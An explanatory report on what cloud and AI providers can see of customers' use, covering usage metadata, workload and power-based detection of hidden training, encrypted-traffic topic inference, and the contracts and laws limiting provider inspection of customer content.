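# What Cloud and AI Providers Can Observe About How Customers Use Their Services

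## Who supplies what, and what information does use create?

Cloud computing means renting computing resources over a network. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the standard account from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes it as on-demand access to a shared pool of servers, storage, networks and applications that customers can take up and release with minimal effort and minimal contact with the provider. Many organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) models in the same way, sending questions over a network to a model that runs on someone else's machines. Because customers need so little contact with the provider, they can usually start work without explaining its purpose.

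Cloud and AI providers forbid some uses of their services, such as mass surveillance of civilians or attacks on other people's computers. Whether a provider can tell that a customer is breaking these rules depends on where the software runs, who holds the account, what the contract allows and which records exist.

### The parties

A cloud company, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google, owns data centres and rents out what is in them. An AI developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, trains a model. The customer holds the account and accepts the contract, and end users are the people who work with the result. Resellers and contractors often stand between these parties.

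Suppose officials in a ministry use an application to summarise reports. A contractor built the application and pays for it through its own AWS account. Each time an official asks for a summary, the application sends the request to one of Anthropic's Claude models, which AWS runs on Bedrock, its service for AI models.

The officials know why they want the summary and what they will do with it. The contractor knows how the application works, including the standing instructions (the "system prompt") that it attaches to every request, and can log what the officials type if it built the application to do so. AWS operates the machines, but its customer is the contractor. In its customer agreement, AWS treats anyone who works under another party's account as an "End User", holds the account holder responsible for that person's conduct, and offers end users no support without a separate agreement.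 AWS may therefore have the contractor's name and payment details but nothing that mentions a ministry. If its systems detect signs of abuse, AWS emails its questions to the address on the account, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, and that address is the contractor's.

Anthropic, which knows the most about the model, knows the least about how customers use it through Amazon Bedrock. *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, an AWS support article, explains that developers have no access to the accounts in which Amazon runs their models.

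The literature on AI supply chains repeatedly describes each party as seeing only part of the system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that developers understand a model's limitations and failures but not how people will use it, while users understand the use but may not know about the failures, so nobody understands the whole. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) says that each party can generally see and control only the components it manages. *Position is Power* (2025) makes the same point about system prompts, where each organisation in the chain sees only the instructions it added. The company hosting the model is a partial exception, because its machines must process the full text of the instructions for the model to follow them, even if none of its employees is allowed to read it.

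Intermediaries can also hide cloud providers from customers. *NIST Cloud Computing Reference Architecture* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2011) describes a "cloud broker" that does this by combining several companies' services into a new one. A reseller may also hold information about the customer. For example, Google Cloud lets authorised resellers who manage an account view its billing information, activity and statistics, and suspend it.

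### The main arrangements

When a customer rents servers and storage, the cloud provider controls the physical machines and the software that divides them into virtual ones. The customer installs and runs everything above that. Liu and colleagues draw the boundary between the physical host's operating system, which the provider controls, and the one inside the virtual machine, for which the customer takes full responsibility.

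With a managed service, the cloud company runs more of the software. It may run a database on which the customer builds an application, or it may run the whole application, such as an email system, while the customer does little more than supply data and choose settings.

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on its developer's or a cloud company's servers and that customers reach over a network. Who receives the prompts depends on which company hosts the model. AWS receives the ministry's prompts, but Anthropic would receive them if the contractor had bought access from Anthropic directly.

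On-premises software runs on the customer's own machines. Some of these machines connect to the vendor for updates and billing, but an air-gapped system has no connection to outside networks, including the vendor's. Microsoft acknowledged in its *statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (2025) that it has no visibility into how customers use its software on their own servers, or into the Israeli defence ministry's government cloud, which other providers support.

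A self-run model is an AI model that the customer operates on machines it controls. It is often an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that after the download, the developer has no central point from which to observe use and cannot take the model back. If the customer runs the model on rented servers, the cloud company can observe what it could on any rented server, but the developer still cannot observe use.

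One project can combine several of these arrangements. The contractor might store copies of the ministry's reports in rented storage and send excerpts to a hosted model, while the ministry keeps the originals on its own servers.

### Customer content, usage metadata and business records

Customer content is what a customer puts into a service or gets out of it, including files, prompts, model responses and other data. If an official uploads a report and the service returns a summary, both are customer content.

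Usage metadata are records about use that do not contain the content. They include times, volumes, locations, the services used and scores from classifiers. A classifier is a program, often a small AI model, that rates text or activity for signs of a forbidden use. For example, a log entry might show that the contractor's account sent 4,000 requests to a model in Frankfurt on a Tuesday.

Business records are the provider's own documents about a customer, such as contracts, invoices, support requests, emails and staff work logs. If the contractor's engineer emails AWS to ask for more capacity "for the ministry project", that email is a business record. It may also be the only way AWS learns that a ministry is involved.

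Much usage metadata exists because providers need it to bill customers. In the scheme that Liu and colleagues set out, customers who rent infrastructure pay for processor hours, the amount of data they store and for how long, and network bandwidth. Customers of finished applications may pay by the number of end users or the time of use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of cloud companies as possible intermediaries in AI regulation, adds records that providers need to set up the machines, such as how many AI chips a customer requests and how it wants them connected. Providers have all of this information even if they never open a customer's files.

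Companies categorize data differently and use different names for the categories, which makes their statements hard to compare. AWS's "Your Content" covers the customer's data and any results the customer computes from them, and its "Account Information" covers the names, contact details and billing details that the customer supplies. Neither definition covers records that AWS generates, such as how long a server ran. Google Cloud groups account details, billing records, usage records and support communications as "Service Data". Microsoft separates "service-generated data" and "diagnostic data" from customer data, and its *Learn key privacy terms and categories of data* adds a category for data that customers provide during technical support. An international standard, ISO/IEC's *Cloud computing and distributed platforms* (2020), has four categories: customer content data, derived data,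 cloud service provider data and account data.

Support requests can mix different categories of information. A support ticket is a business record, but a screenshot attached to it may show customer content, which the provider then has without having sought it.

### Could it see, may it look, does it look, does it keep?

A company's statement that it "does not monitor" its customers, or "cannot see" their data, might be an answer to any of four questions.

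- *Could the provider see it?* This depends on engineering: whether the information reaches machines under the provider's control in a form that it can read. Encryption, for example, can make stored files unreadable to the company that stores them.
- *May it look?* Contracts, customer settings and law decide this.
- *Does it look?* A provider with both the means and the permission may still have no person or program examining the material.
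- *Does it keep it?* A prompt that a provider deletes after answering is out of reach of any later inquiry.

The answers can differ for a single request. When the contractor's application sends a request to Claude Fable 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, on Bedrock, the text has to pass through AWS's machines, although AWS describes the service's design as "zero operator access", with exceptions for detecting abuse. According to AWS's *Data retention*, a customer without an exemption must set its account to the mode that allows human review by AWS, or Bedrock refuses the request. Choosing that mode does not mean that anyone reads the text. For the earlier Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS limits possible human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged. AWS keeps Fable 5.2 prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and Anthropic receives none of them. With Claude Opus 4.8, on the same service and under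 the same account setting, AWS keeps nothing.

Retention also varies with the kind of information. Google Cloud keeps most types of Service Data for up to 180 days, or longer if it suspects fraud or abuse, but typically keeps payment records for at least five years. Payment records are therefore more likely than logs to be available to an investigator a year after an event.

### Acceptable use policies and the need for evidence

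An acceptable use policy is the part of a contract that lists what a customer may not do with the service. AWS last updated its short policy in 2021. Customers may not use its services for illegal or fraudulent activity, or to violate the rights of others, promote violence, terrorism or child sexual abuse, break into or disrupt computer systems, or send spam. AWS may investigate suspected violations and disable the material involved, and the customer agrees to help remedy violations.

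Such policies bind governments as well as companies. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms that the company's ban on mass surveillance of civilians applies to Israel's defence ministry, as it does to every customer. Developers also restrict the use of open-weight models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) shows, for instance, that DeepSeek's licence restricts military use and that breaching the Llama 4 policy can end the user's licence.

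A prohibition lets the provider act once it finds that a customer has broken it. AWS may suspend an account at once if it "reasonably determine[s]" that the customer or an end user is in material breach. (Its standard agreement also lets it end the relationship for any reason on 30 days' notice, so it can drop a customer it merely distrusts.) Grounds for such a finding are hard to get when the rule concerns the purpose of the work. Recordings of phone calls take up the same space whether a bank keeps them to train its staff or an intelligence unit keeps them to watch a population, so a provider that guesses at the purpose may cut off a lawful customer.

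Microsoft faced this difficulty in 2025. In May it announced that its reviews had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms. On August 6 *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened a second review. In September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had not accessed the ministry's content. Using financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, the reviewers found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's account, including figures on the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and information on its use of AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's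 sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. The storage figures could corroborate a report about what the files held but could not have revealed their contents on their own.

A developer that releases an open-weight model may have a use policy but almost no way to enforce it. Many developers ask for contact details and acceptance of the policy before the download. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) notes, in a discussion of AI-generated sexual abuse imagery, that this only records who obtained the model.

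Vendors of software that runs on customers' premises usually have somewhat more information about its use. Microsoft's terms for Azure SQL Edge, a database that customers install on their own devices, allow it to collect data to provide management services and to meter usage for billing, but Microsoft does not control the environment the software runs in.

Leaving aside permission and retention, this is what normally reaches the supplier under each arrangement:

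| Arrangement | Customer content | Usage metadata | Business records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented servers and storage | On the cloud company's machines, though encryption may make it unreadable | Server hours, data volumes, network traffic, locations | Contract, invoices, support requests, emails |
| Managed services | Inside software that the cloud company runs | The same, plus measures such as the number of users | The same |
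| Hosted model | Prompts and responses reach the host; a developer that is not the host may receive none | Request times and volumes, classifier scores, all with the host | The host's papers on the account holder, who may not be the end user |
| Software on the customer's premises | None, unless the customer sends it, for example with a support request | Billing meters and optional diagnostics; none over a network from an air-gapped system | Licence, invoices, support requests |
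| Self-run open-weight model | None reaches the developer | None reaches the developer | At most, contact details and an accepted policy from the download |

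## What can a cloud provider tell without reading customer content?

Cloud providers collect usage metadata for maintenance as well as for billing. To keep rented servers working, they measure temperature, power and network traffic.

### What the provider records

Suppose the contractor in the earlier example takes on a second project and rents servers from AWS to store and transcribe recorded phone calls. Besides the account details, AWS has the internet addresses from which the contractor's engineers log in. It knows which services the contractor buys and in which region, how many terabytes it stores, how much data moves in and out, and how many hours it uses each machine, including those with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. AWS's network must also use the destination address of every packet of data the servers send in order to deliver it, though a provider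 doesn't necessarily record those addresses.

*Governing Through the Cloud* gives the most detailed account of such records. For the paper, Lennart Heim and seven co-authors read providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that providers already collect account details, billing data and measurements of whole clusters of servers, such as power consumption. Some also collect measurements from inside individual servers, such as how busy each GPU's cores and memory are. Providers typically design their services so that they cannot keep or inspect a customer's code, training data or model settings.

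The paper also considers what each measurement could indicate and how easily a customer could disguise its activity:

| Record | What it can indicate | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs ordered and the network connecting them | Whether the customer could train a large model | Hardly, since the provider supplies the hardware |
| Hours in use | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly, since the bill depends on it |
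| Power draw | How hard the machines are working, and perhaps at what kind of job | Yes, at a substantial loss of efficiency |
| Traffic between servers | Whether many servers are working on the same job | Yes, possibly at a substantial loss of efficiency |
| GPU core and memory use | Steady use suggests training a model, and variable use suggests running one | Yes, at a substantial loss of efficiency |

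Account details are easier to falsify, which is one reason for proposals to make providers check customers' identities.

A provider can use the first two rows of the table to estimate how much computing a customer has done. It multiplies the number of GPUs by their maximum speed, the share of that speed the customer achieved and the time in use. For example, 10,000 GPUs that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running at 40% of their maximum speed for 30 days, perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Everything in that calculation except the 40% comes from the customer's order and bill. The result is an upper limit for any single job, because the customer may have trained many small models instead of one large one.

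None of this identifies the customer's software. *CloudProphet* (2023), a method for predicting how fast applications will run in the cloud, assumes that privacy policies prevent the provider from knowing which application is running inside a rented virtual machine.

### How much can a provider infer from the amount of data?

Take 11,500 terabytes, the amount of Israeli military data that *The Guardian* reported on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. That is 9.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits, and dividing it by the number of bits in a second of recording gives the length of the recordings that would fit:

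- about 200 million hours of audio at 128 kilobits per second, a common rate for podcasts
- about 2.1 billion hours of audio at 12.2 kilobits per second, a rate that mobile networks use for speech
- about 5 million hours of video at 5 megabits per second.

Even if a provider knew the files were audio, it could be wrong about their total length by a factor of ten. Knowing the right length still wouldn't show why the customer had made the recordings. A call-centre company with 50,000 staff who each spend 1,500 hours a year on the phone would record 200 million hours in less than three years. About 580 security cameras running day and night would record 5 million hours of video in one year.

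Other records can help narrow down what the data is. If the customer also buys a transcription service, some of the data is probably speech, and if it buys translation too, the speech is probably in more than one language.

Volume is more useful for ruling out uses. Two terabytes can hold about 360,000 hours of calls at the lower audio rate, so a customer with only that much storage cannot be storing every phone call in a large country.

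### Recognising the kind of work

A provider can also try to infer what kind of job a customer is running from how the job uses the hardware, which researchers call workload classification. When an AI model answers a question (known as "inference"), data passes forward through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each of the model's parameters should change, and then updates the parameters. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a text uses about three times as much energy as inference on a text of the same length.

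Large training runs keep thousands of GPUs working in step for weeks, with heavy traffic between them and little to the outside world. A chatbot service's activity rises and falls with demand. Cryptocurrency mining repeats the same kind of calculation continuously.

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) describes an early test in which researchers ran ten common types of neural network on a research cluster, labelled more than 3,400 jobs by hand and assembled over 17,000 recordings of GPU activity. Classifiers trained on data from this cluster told the ten types apart with 95% accuracy, according to *Governing Through the Cloud*, but that paper doubts that such results would carry over to a commercial cloud. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, with standard software on a few kinds of hardware. An error rate of 5% could also be far too high if each mistake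 meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. And a customer with something to hide might change the pattern of GPU activity to avoid detection.

Rahman and Tajdari tested a classifier against deliberate disguise, including the case of a cloud customer who rents GPUs and tries to pass off training as something else. The classifier used nine measurements taken once a second from Nvidia GPUs, such as power, temperature and memory use. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. The runs included AI jobs, scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of them, the researchers disguised training, for instance by mixing it with inference or imitating a mining program.

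The classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. On undisguised jobs, it was at least 99% accurate even for types of GPU that were not in its training data. The hardest disguises to detect were made by an evader who could study an earlier version of the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari found that the new version was 43% to 87% accurate against those disguises when it had not been trained on the particular one, and 100% accurate when it had.

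The classifier's alarms are less reliable when training is rare. It wrongly flagged about 3% of recordings that contained no training. If one recording in a hundred came from a training run, roughly three out of four alarms would be false. A provider could wait for repeated alarms before acting, but a legitimate job that resembles training will keep setting them off.

### Measuring the power supply

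Some customers rent an entire physical server without the provider's management software, an arrangement called "bare metal". The customer then controls the software that reads the GPU's measurements and could falsify them. But the provider still supplies the electricity and can measure how much the server uses with its own meter on the power cable.

Three studies from the second half of 2026 examine what such a meter could detect. Their methods are intended for outside inspectors who do not trust the data centre's operator, but a provider could use them on its customers. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 GPU and made 930 five-second recordings. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models absent from its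 training data. Training stood out mainly because power dips briefly each time the chip updates the model's parameters.

The four methods tested for disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69%. When tested on each disguise after being trained on only the other three, a classifier still caught chunked updates, slowed-down training and training mixed with decoy inference at least 99% of the time. It caught 48% to 88% of cases in which the operator trained only a small add-on to the model and scattered the updates among ordinary inference. Adding a rule that checks for the dip in power raised this to at least 98%.

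A monitor can also learn what permitted work looks like and flag anything else. This could suit a cloud contract in which the customer declares what it will run. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested the idea on one GPU with a small model. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

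The monitor's weak point is the reference recording from which it learns what is normal. Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches of permitted work used to set the alarm threshold. The monitor then completely missed one of the hidden training runs, and it raised no extra alarms on permitted work that might have revealed the problem. A customer who knew when the provider was making the recording could exploit this.

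Metering a whole building's power is cheaper than fitting a sensor to every GPU. In a large training run, the GPUs alternate about once a second between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that looking for this rhythm in simulated power readings detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise, which varied the amount of work between updates, hid training in 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87% of the runs. In a small experiment, this disguise required 93% more computing to train a model to the same standard.

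The simulation gave a single job 90% of the building's AI power. Many customers share a commercial data centre, so there may be no such dominant job. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that their method detects a rhythm, not training itself. Running a model over a large batch of documents can produce a similar rhythm, as can some non-AI software.

### What has changed since 2024?

*Governing Through the Cloud* left open whether classification would still work if customers deliberately disguised their activity. The 2026 experiments suggest that a customer can hide training from a monitor, but that doing so usually makes the training slower or more expensive. The disguises also appear to work much less well once the monitor has seen them.

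Other problems the paper raised remain. A customer can split its work among several providers so that each sees only part of it. The patterns also change as developers adopt new hardware and training methods, so a classifier needs regular updating. The new evidence still comes from simulations and jobs the researchers ran themselves, so the error rate among a commercial provider's real customers is unknown.

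The 2024 paper's main example was a US executive order that required developers to report training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The paper proposed that cloud companies use the computing estimates described above to help check those reports. The government rescinded the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

Even a perfect classifier would do little to help enforce most acceptable use policies. Cloud companies sell computing for training and running AI models, so finding that a customer is doing either is not evidence of a violation.

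### Cryptocurrency mining

Knowing that a machine is mining cryptocurrency is often enough to justify warning the customer. Criminals who break into a cloud account often use it to mine, leaving the customer with the bill. Google Cloud's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* cites an earlier company report that found mining on 86% of compromised cloud machines. A hospital would almost certainly want to know if its server started mining.

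Google's detection tool can observe much more of the customer's machine than a power meter can. It is part of the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical server into virtual machines, so the customer does not have to install anything, and an intruder who controls only the virtual machine cannot uninstall it. The tool periodically examines the virtual machine's memory, extracts information such as the names of running programs, the processor time each one uses, and digital fingerprints of blocks of memory, and compares these with the characteristics of known mining programs. According to Google Cloud, the findings go to Security Command Center, the service through which customers manage their security. The tool also looks for other malicious software, including rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence.

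A running machine's memory can contain anything the customer is working on, including documents and passwords. Google's tool therefore shows that a provider can technically reach customer content inside an ordinary virtual machine, unless special hardware shields the memory. The tool itself extracts much less. Google turns it on automatically for organisations that subscribe to the Premium version of its security service, and Google Cloud's *Use Virtual Machine Threat Detection* explains how to turn it off.

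This arrangement works because the customer is usually the victim. A customer who was breaking the rules on purpose could disable the scan. The tool also depends on recognising particular programs, so it could miss a surveillance system built from the same databases and speech-recognition software that thousands of other customers use.

### Inference from encrypted traffic

Customers often use rented servers to send requests to an AI model that another company hosts. Encryption prevents the cloud provider from reading these requests as they cross its network, but it does not hide the timing or size of each packet. Chatbots usually send their answers a few words at a time, so the packets' sizes and timing reflect the length of each piece and how fast the model produces it.

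In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an eavesdropper could use these patterns to find conversations about a chosen subject. They asked 28 AI models about the legality of money laundering in 100 different phrasings and mixed these questions with more than 11,000 unrelated ones. They trained classifiers on the size and timing of the encrypted packets.

For most of the models, the classifiers separated the two groups almost perfectly. If only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, an eavesdropper could find an estimated 5% to 20% of those conversations without any false alarms for 17 of the models. Amazon's and Google's models leaked less.

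iTnews reported in *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* that OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI have introduced countermeasures, and that there was no sign anyone had used the technique outside research. McDonald and Bar Or tested adding random padding, sending words in larger groups and inserting dummy packets. Each defence made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely.

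Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) later extended the method in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, collecting encrypted traffic from 60,000 exchanges with ten AI models. They identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and the type of request, such as summarising or writing code, with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing among the six types. They also recorded traffic from teams of AI agents, programs that use models to carry out tasks in several steps, and identified the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy.

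In these experiments, the classifier chose from a short list of answers and had been trained on examples of each. A cloud provider would face traffic from many applications, most of them unlike its training examples. It could search for a subject it had prepared for in advance, but it could not use these methods to find out what an arbitrary conversation was about.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find unauthorised AI agents on their own computers, adds that traffic analysis gives only a probability and does not identify the person or program responsible. It also argues that inferring topics comes "uncomfortably close to the content" that a monitoring tool should leave alone. A provider could infer topics without decrypting any prompts, so a promise not to read customer content might not rule this out.

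## What have providers promised not to look at?

A provider that sees suspicious usage metadata might want to open the customer's files. It often has the technical ability to do so, but its contract and the law may not allow it. Standard cloud contracts leave ownership of content with the customer, but they also let the provider use it for certain purposes.

### What the contracts permit

In its customer agreement, last revised in June 2026, AWS promises not to access or use content except "as necessary to maintain or provide the Services" or to comply with the law or a binding government order. Its acceptable use policy doesn't specify whether AWS may open files when it investigates a suspected violation. If the two documents conflict, the customer agreement prevails.

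Suppose AWS suspects that the contractor in the earlier example is storing phone calls recorded through mass surveillance. To listen to the recordings, AWS would have to argue that checking for a violation is necessary to maintain or provide its services. That argument would be fairly strong if the contractor were using AWS's servers to attack other computers, because that could endanger the service itself. It is weaker here, because the files are only being stored and the harm falls on people with no connection to AWS.

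Google Cloud reserves a much clearer right to investigate any "potential violation" of its acceptable use policy, which may include reviewing the customer's applications and data. Its October 2025 terms had the same clause (Google Cloud, 2025). However, a data protection agreement takes precedence over these terms. In Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*, the customer instructs Google to process its data only "to provide, secure, and monitor the Services" and as the customer further directs. Google's staff may access the data only as strictly necessary to follow those instructions. Google's permission to review files during an investigation probably comes from the word "monitor", which the addendum does not define.

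The April 2025 edition of Microsoft's data protection addendum lets Microsoft use customer content for two purposes: providing its products, which includes fixing faults and improving security, and a short list of "business operations" such as billing (Microsoft, 2025). Neither purpose expressly includes investigating breaches of the acceptable use policy. Microsoft could argue that searching for forbidden uses improves security, but that would require a broad reading of "security". Microsoft has since published a November 2026 edition, but customers keep the terms that applied when they subscribed or last renewed, so the older edition can still be in force.

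For its AI services, however, Microsoft may run classifiers to detect violations "as part of providing" the services. That phrase makes automated scanning part of a purpose the addendum already permits.

AI developers' contracts tend to include policy enforcement as a routine purpose for using customer content. OpenAI's business terms of late 2023, for example, allowed it to use customer content to provide its services, comply with the law and enforce its policies. A developer can waive some of this access, as in the zero data retention arrangements that some customers obtain. When customers used Claude through Google's cloud, Anthropic received usage data, such as notifications about volume, to monitor compliance with its policy, but it did not receive prompts or responses (Anthropic, 2024).

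### Asking questions and cutting off service

A provider can also ask a customer how it uses the service. Anthropic requires schools to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and how they use the service. AWS's policy more narrowly requires customers to help remedy violations, though AWS may consider whether a customer has its own procedures for preventing them. Asking could reveal a purpose that files and measurements don't show, but a customer that is knowingly breaking the rules has a strong reason to lie.

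Providers also use contracts to pass some of the monitoring on to customers. OpenAI holds customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, including what people do through applications the customers have built. Google Cloud requires customers that mainly host other people's content to publish rules and to accept and act on complaints.

The standard terms for suspending service are looser than those for reading content:

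| Provider | When it may suspend or limit service |
|---|---|
| AWS | Immediately on notice, if it reasonably determines that the use poses a security risk, could be fraudulent, could expose AWS or someone else to liability, or materially breaches the agreement |
| Microsoft | After reasonable notice of a violation, or immediately if it believes that is required; for AI services, it may limit access on a "reasonable basis to believe" that a violation has occurred |
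| Google Cloud | If the customer fails to correct a violation within 24 hours of a request, or immediately in certain cases |

Google's 24-hour period offers less protection than it seems to, because Google can suspend immediately for a breach of certain restrictions, including the one against using the service in violation of the acceptable use policy.

None of these clauses requires the provider to read a file before acting. AWS could suspend the contractor after a credible newspaper report because the storage could expose someone to liability, even though AWS's right to check the recordings was doubtful. If the report was wrong, the customer might lose access to a working system over a claim that its files would have disproved.

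The contracts do not oblige the provider to use these rights. Both AWS and Google also exclude rights for third parties, so a person whose calls a customer had recorded could not use the contract to make either company investigate, although other laws might help.

Microsoft's and Google Cloud's addenda let customers check on the provider but give the provider no matching right to audit what customers do with the service. Microsoft commissions independent security audits at least once a year and lets customers request further audits if the reports do not meet their legal needs. Google Cloud offers similar reviews.

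The promises also differ in how easily the provider can change them. AWS can revise its agreement by posting a new version, which takes effect at once. Google may not update its data addendum to widen what it does with customers' personal data unless the law requires the change or the addendum expressly permits it. Microsoft generally fixes its terms for the length of a subscription.

### Acting on the customer's instructions

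The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) reinforces these promises. It distinguishes a "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, from a "processor", which handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the earlier example, the ministry would normally be the controller of the personal data in its reports, the contractor would be its processor, and AWS would be a further processor working for the contractor.

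Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. If AWS searched the reports for its own reasons, it would be deciding the purpose of the search and would count as a controller for it. AWS would then need its own legal basis, such as a legitimate interest in preventing abuse. That basis alone is not enough for especially sensitive data, such as health information or political opinions.

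The GDPR therefore doesn't forbid providers from looking for misuse. A provider can include the search in the customer's instructions, as Google does by having its customers instruct it to "monitor" the services. Microsoft treats the whole customer agreement, the product documentation and the customer's own settings as instructions. So what a processor may look at depends heavily on how it worded the contract and which settings the customer chose.

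A processor must also warn the controller if it thinks an instruction breaks data protection law, but a company that never examines the content will seldom have grounds to do so. In their addenda, Microsoft states that it does not determine whether a customer's data falls under any particular law, and Google disclaims any obligation to assess the data for that purpose.

### What US law lets a provider do

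The main US statute on the privacy of electronic messages is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. One part forbids intercepting communications in transit, but exempts a provider's employees when interception is a necessary part of delivering the service or protecting the provider's "rights or property". Companies that carry voice calls for the public may not use this exemption for random monitoring, apart from checks on equipment and quality.

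Another part, the Stored Communications Act, covers messages held on a provider's systems. It punishes unauthorised access but exempts access that the provider authorises. It therefore would not normally stop a cloud company from opening files on its own servers, so the customer has to rely mainly on the contract.

Microsoft used this freedom in 2012, when it searched a blogger's Hotmail account to find out which employee had leaked Windows software. Its terms of service permitted the search. Court documents made the case public in 2014, and Microsoft faced heavy criticism. Although the law had not changed, the company promised to refer such cases to law enforcement in future instead of inspecting private content itself.

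US law is stricter about passing content to someone else. A provider that serves the public generally needs the customer's consent, a legal order or a specific exception. The exceptions include protecting the provider's own rights or property and, for disclosures to the government, an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. A provider could use the property exception to report an attack on its network, but that exception fits poorly when a customer uses ordinary storage to harm other people, because the provider's own property is not at risk. The rules are looser for records that contain no content, which a provider may generally give to anyone except a government body.

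### No general duty to monitor

Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, bars governments from imposing a general obligation on online intermediaries to monitor the information they store or to search for signs of illegal activity. The act covers hosting services, including cloud storage. Authorities can still order a provider to act against specific illegal content.

This rule does not prevent a company from monitoring by choice. Under Article 7, a provider that investigates voluntarily, carefully and in good faith does not lose its protection from liability merely because it investigated. But the protection covers illegal content only if the provider doesn't know about it or removes it quickly after finding out, so a provider that searches its customers' files may find things it then has to act on. Hosts must also tell the authorities if they learn anything that makes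 them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety.

The law therefore gives providers a reason to respond to complaints, but much less reason to search without one. A provider that keeps its privacy promises avoids the expense of searching and the risk of learning something that could make it liable.

### Usage metadata and support data

Providers have usually promised less about usage metadata than about content. Dutch government investigations did much to change this for Microsoft. In 2018 the consultancy Privacy Company assessed Microsoft Office for the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security. It found that Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook were sending Microsoft large amounts of diagnostic data about what individual employees did, and that Microsoft gave customers little information or choice about this. Between 23,000 and 25,000 types of event could trigger a record, and 20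 to 30 engineering teams worked with the data. Some records included pieces of content, such as email subject lines.

The ministry negotiated new terms under which Microsoft agreed to act as a processor for much of this data and to use it for fewer purposes. In November 2019, Microsoft announced that it would extend changes it had developed with the ministry to its commercial customers worldwide.

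The 2025 addendum keeps this approach. Microsoft may turn usage logs into aggregate statistics and calculate statistics about customer content, both without accessing or analysing the content itself. It may do this for billing and account management, staff commissions and partner incentives, internal reporting and planning, and financial reporting. The list does not include detecting forbidden uses, but that does not appear to prevent Microsoft from consulting the resulting business records later. For example, an invoice for a ministry's storage contains no customer content and need not identify any individual, so the addendum's main limits on use would not cover it.

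When Privacy Company assessed Google's office software for the same ministry in 2020 and 2021, Google considered itself a processor only for the content that customers supplied. It claimed to be the controller for other personal data, including records of how employees used the software, which let it decide for itself what to use that data for. The assessors considered this a high risk to privacy. In 2021 Google agreed in its contract with the Dutch public sector to act as a processor for most of that data, while keeping a limited list of purposes of its own.

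Support data also have their own rules. Microsoft calls files that a customer sends with a support request "Professional Services Data" and may use them to investigate and fix problems. It deletes the files once they have served their purpose, or earlier if the customer asks. By contrast, it keeps content stored in an online service for 90 days after a subscription ends, then deletes it within another 90 days. If the support team passes a request to the engineers who build the product, the request falls into another category with its own commitments.

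An engineer working on a support request may therefore see files that the company's investigators would have no clear right to open. The contract permits the engineer to use those files to solve the customer's problem, but it is unclear whether the engineer could pass them to a colleague who enforces the acceptable use policy.

### How a large customer can negotiate less scrutiny

Small customers generally accept the published terms, but large ones can negotiate. Google Cloud says its online terms do not apply to a customer that has signed a separate "offline" contract for the same services. The published investigation clause therefore shows what Google may do with an ordinary account, but a government's account may have different terms.

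A provider can offer a customer separate terms without weakening the rules on use. In a version of its terms for US federal buyers, Anthropic still requires compliance with its usage policy, though it accepts that these customers need only follow federal law to meet their data protection obligations.

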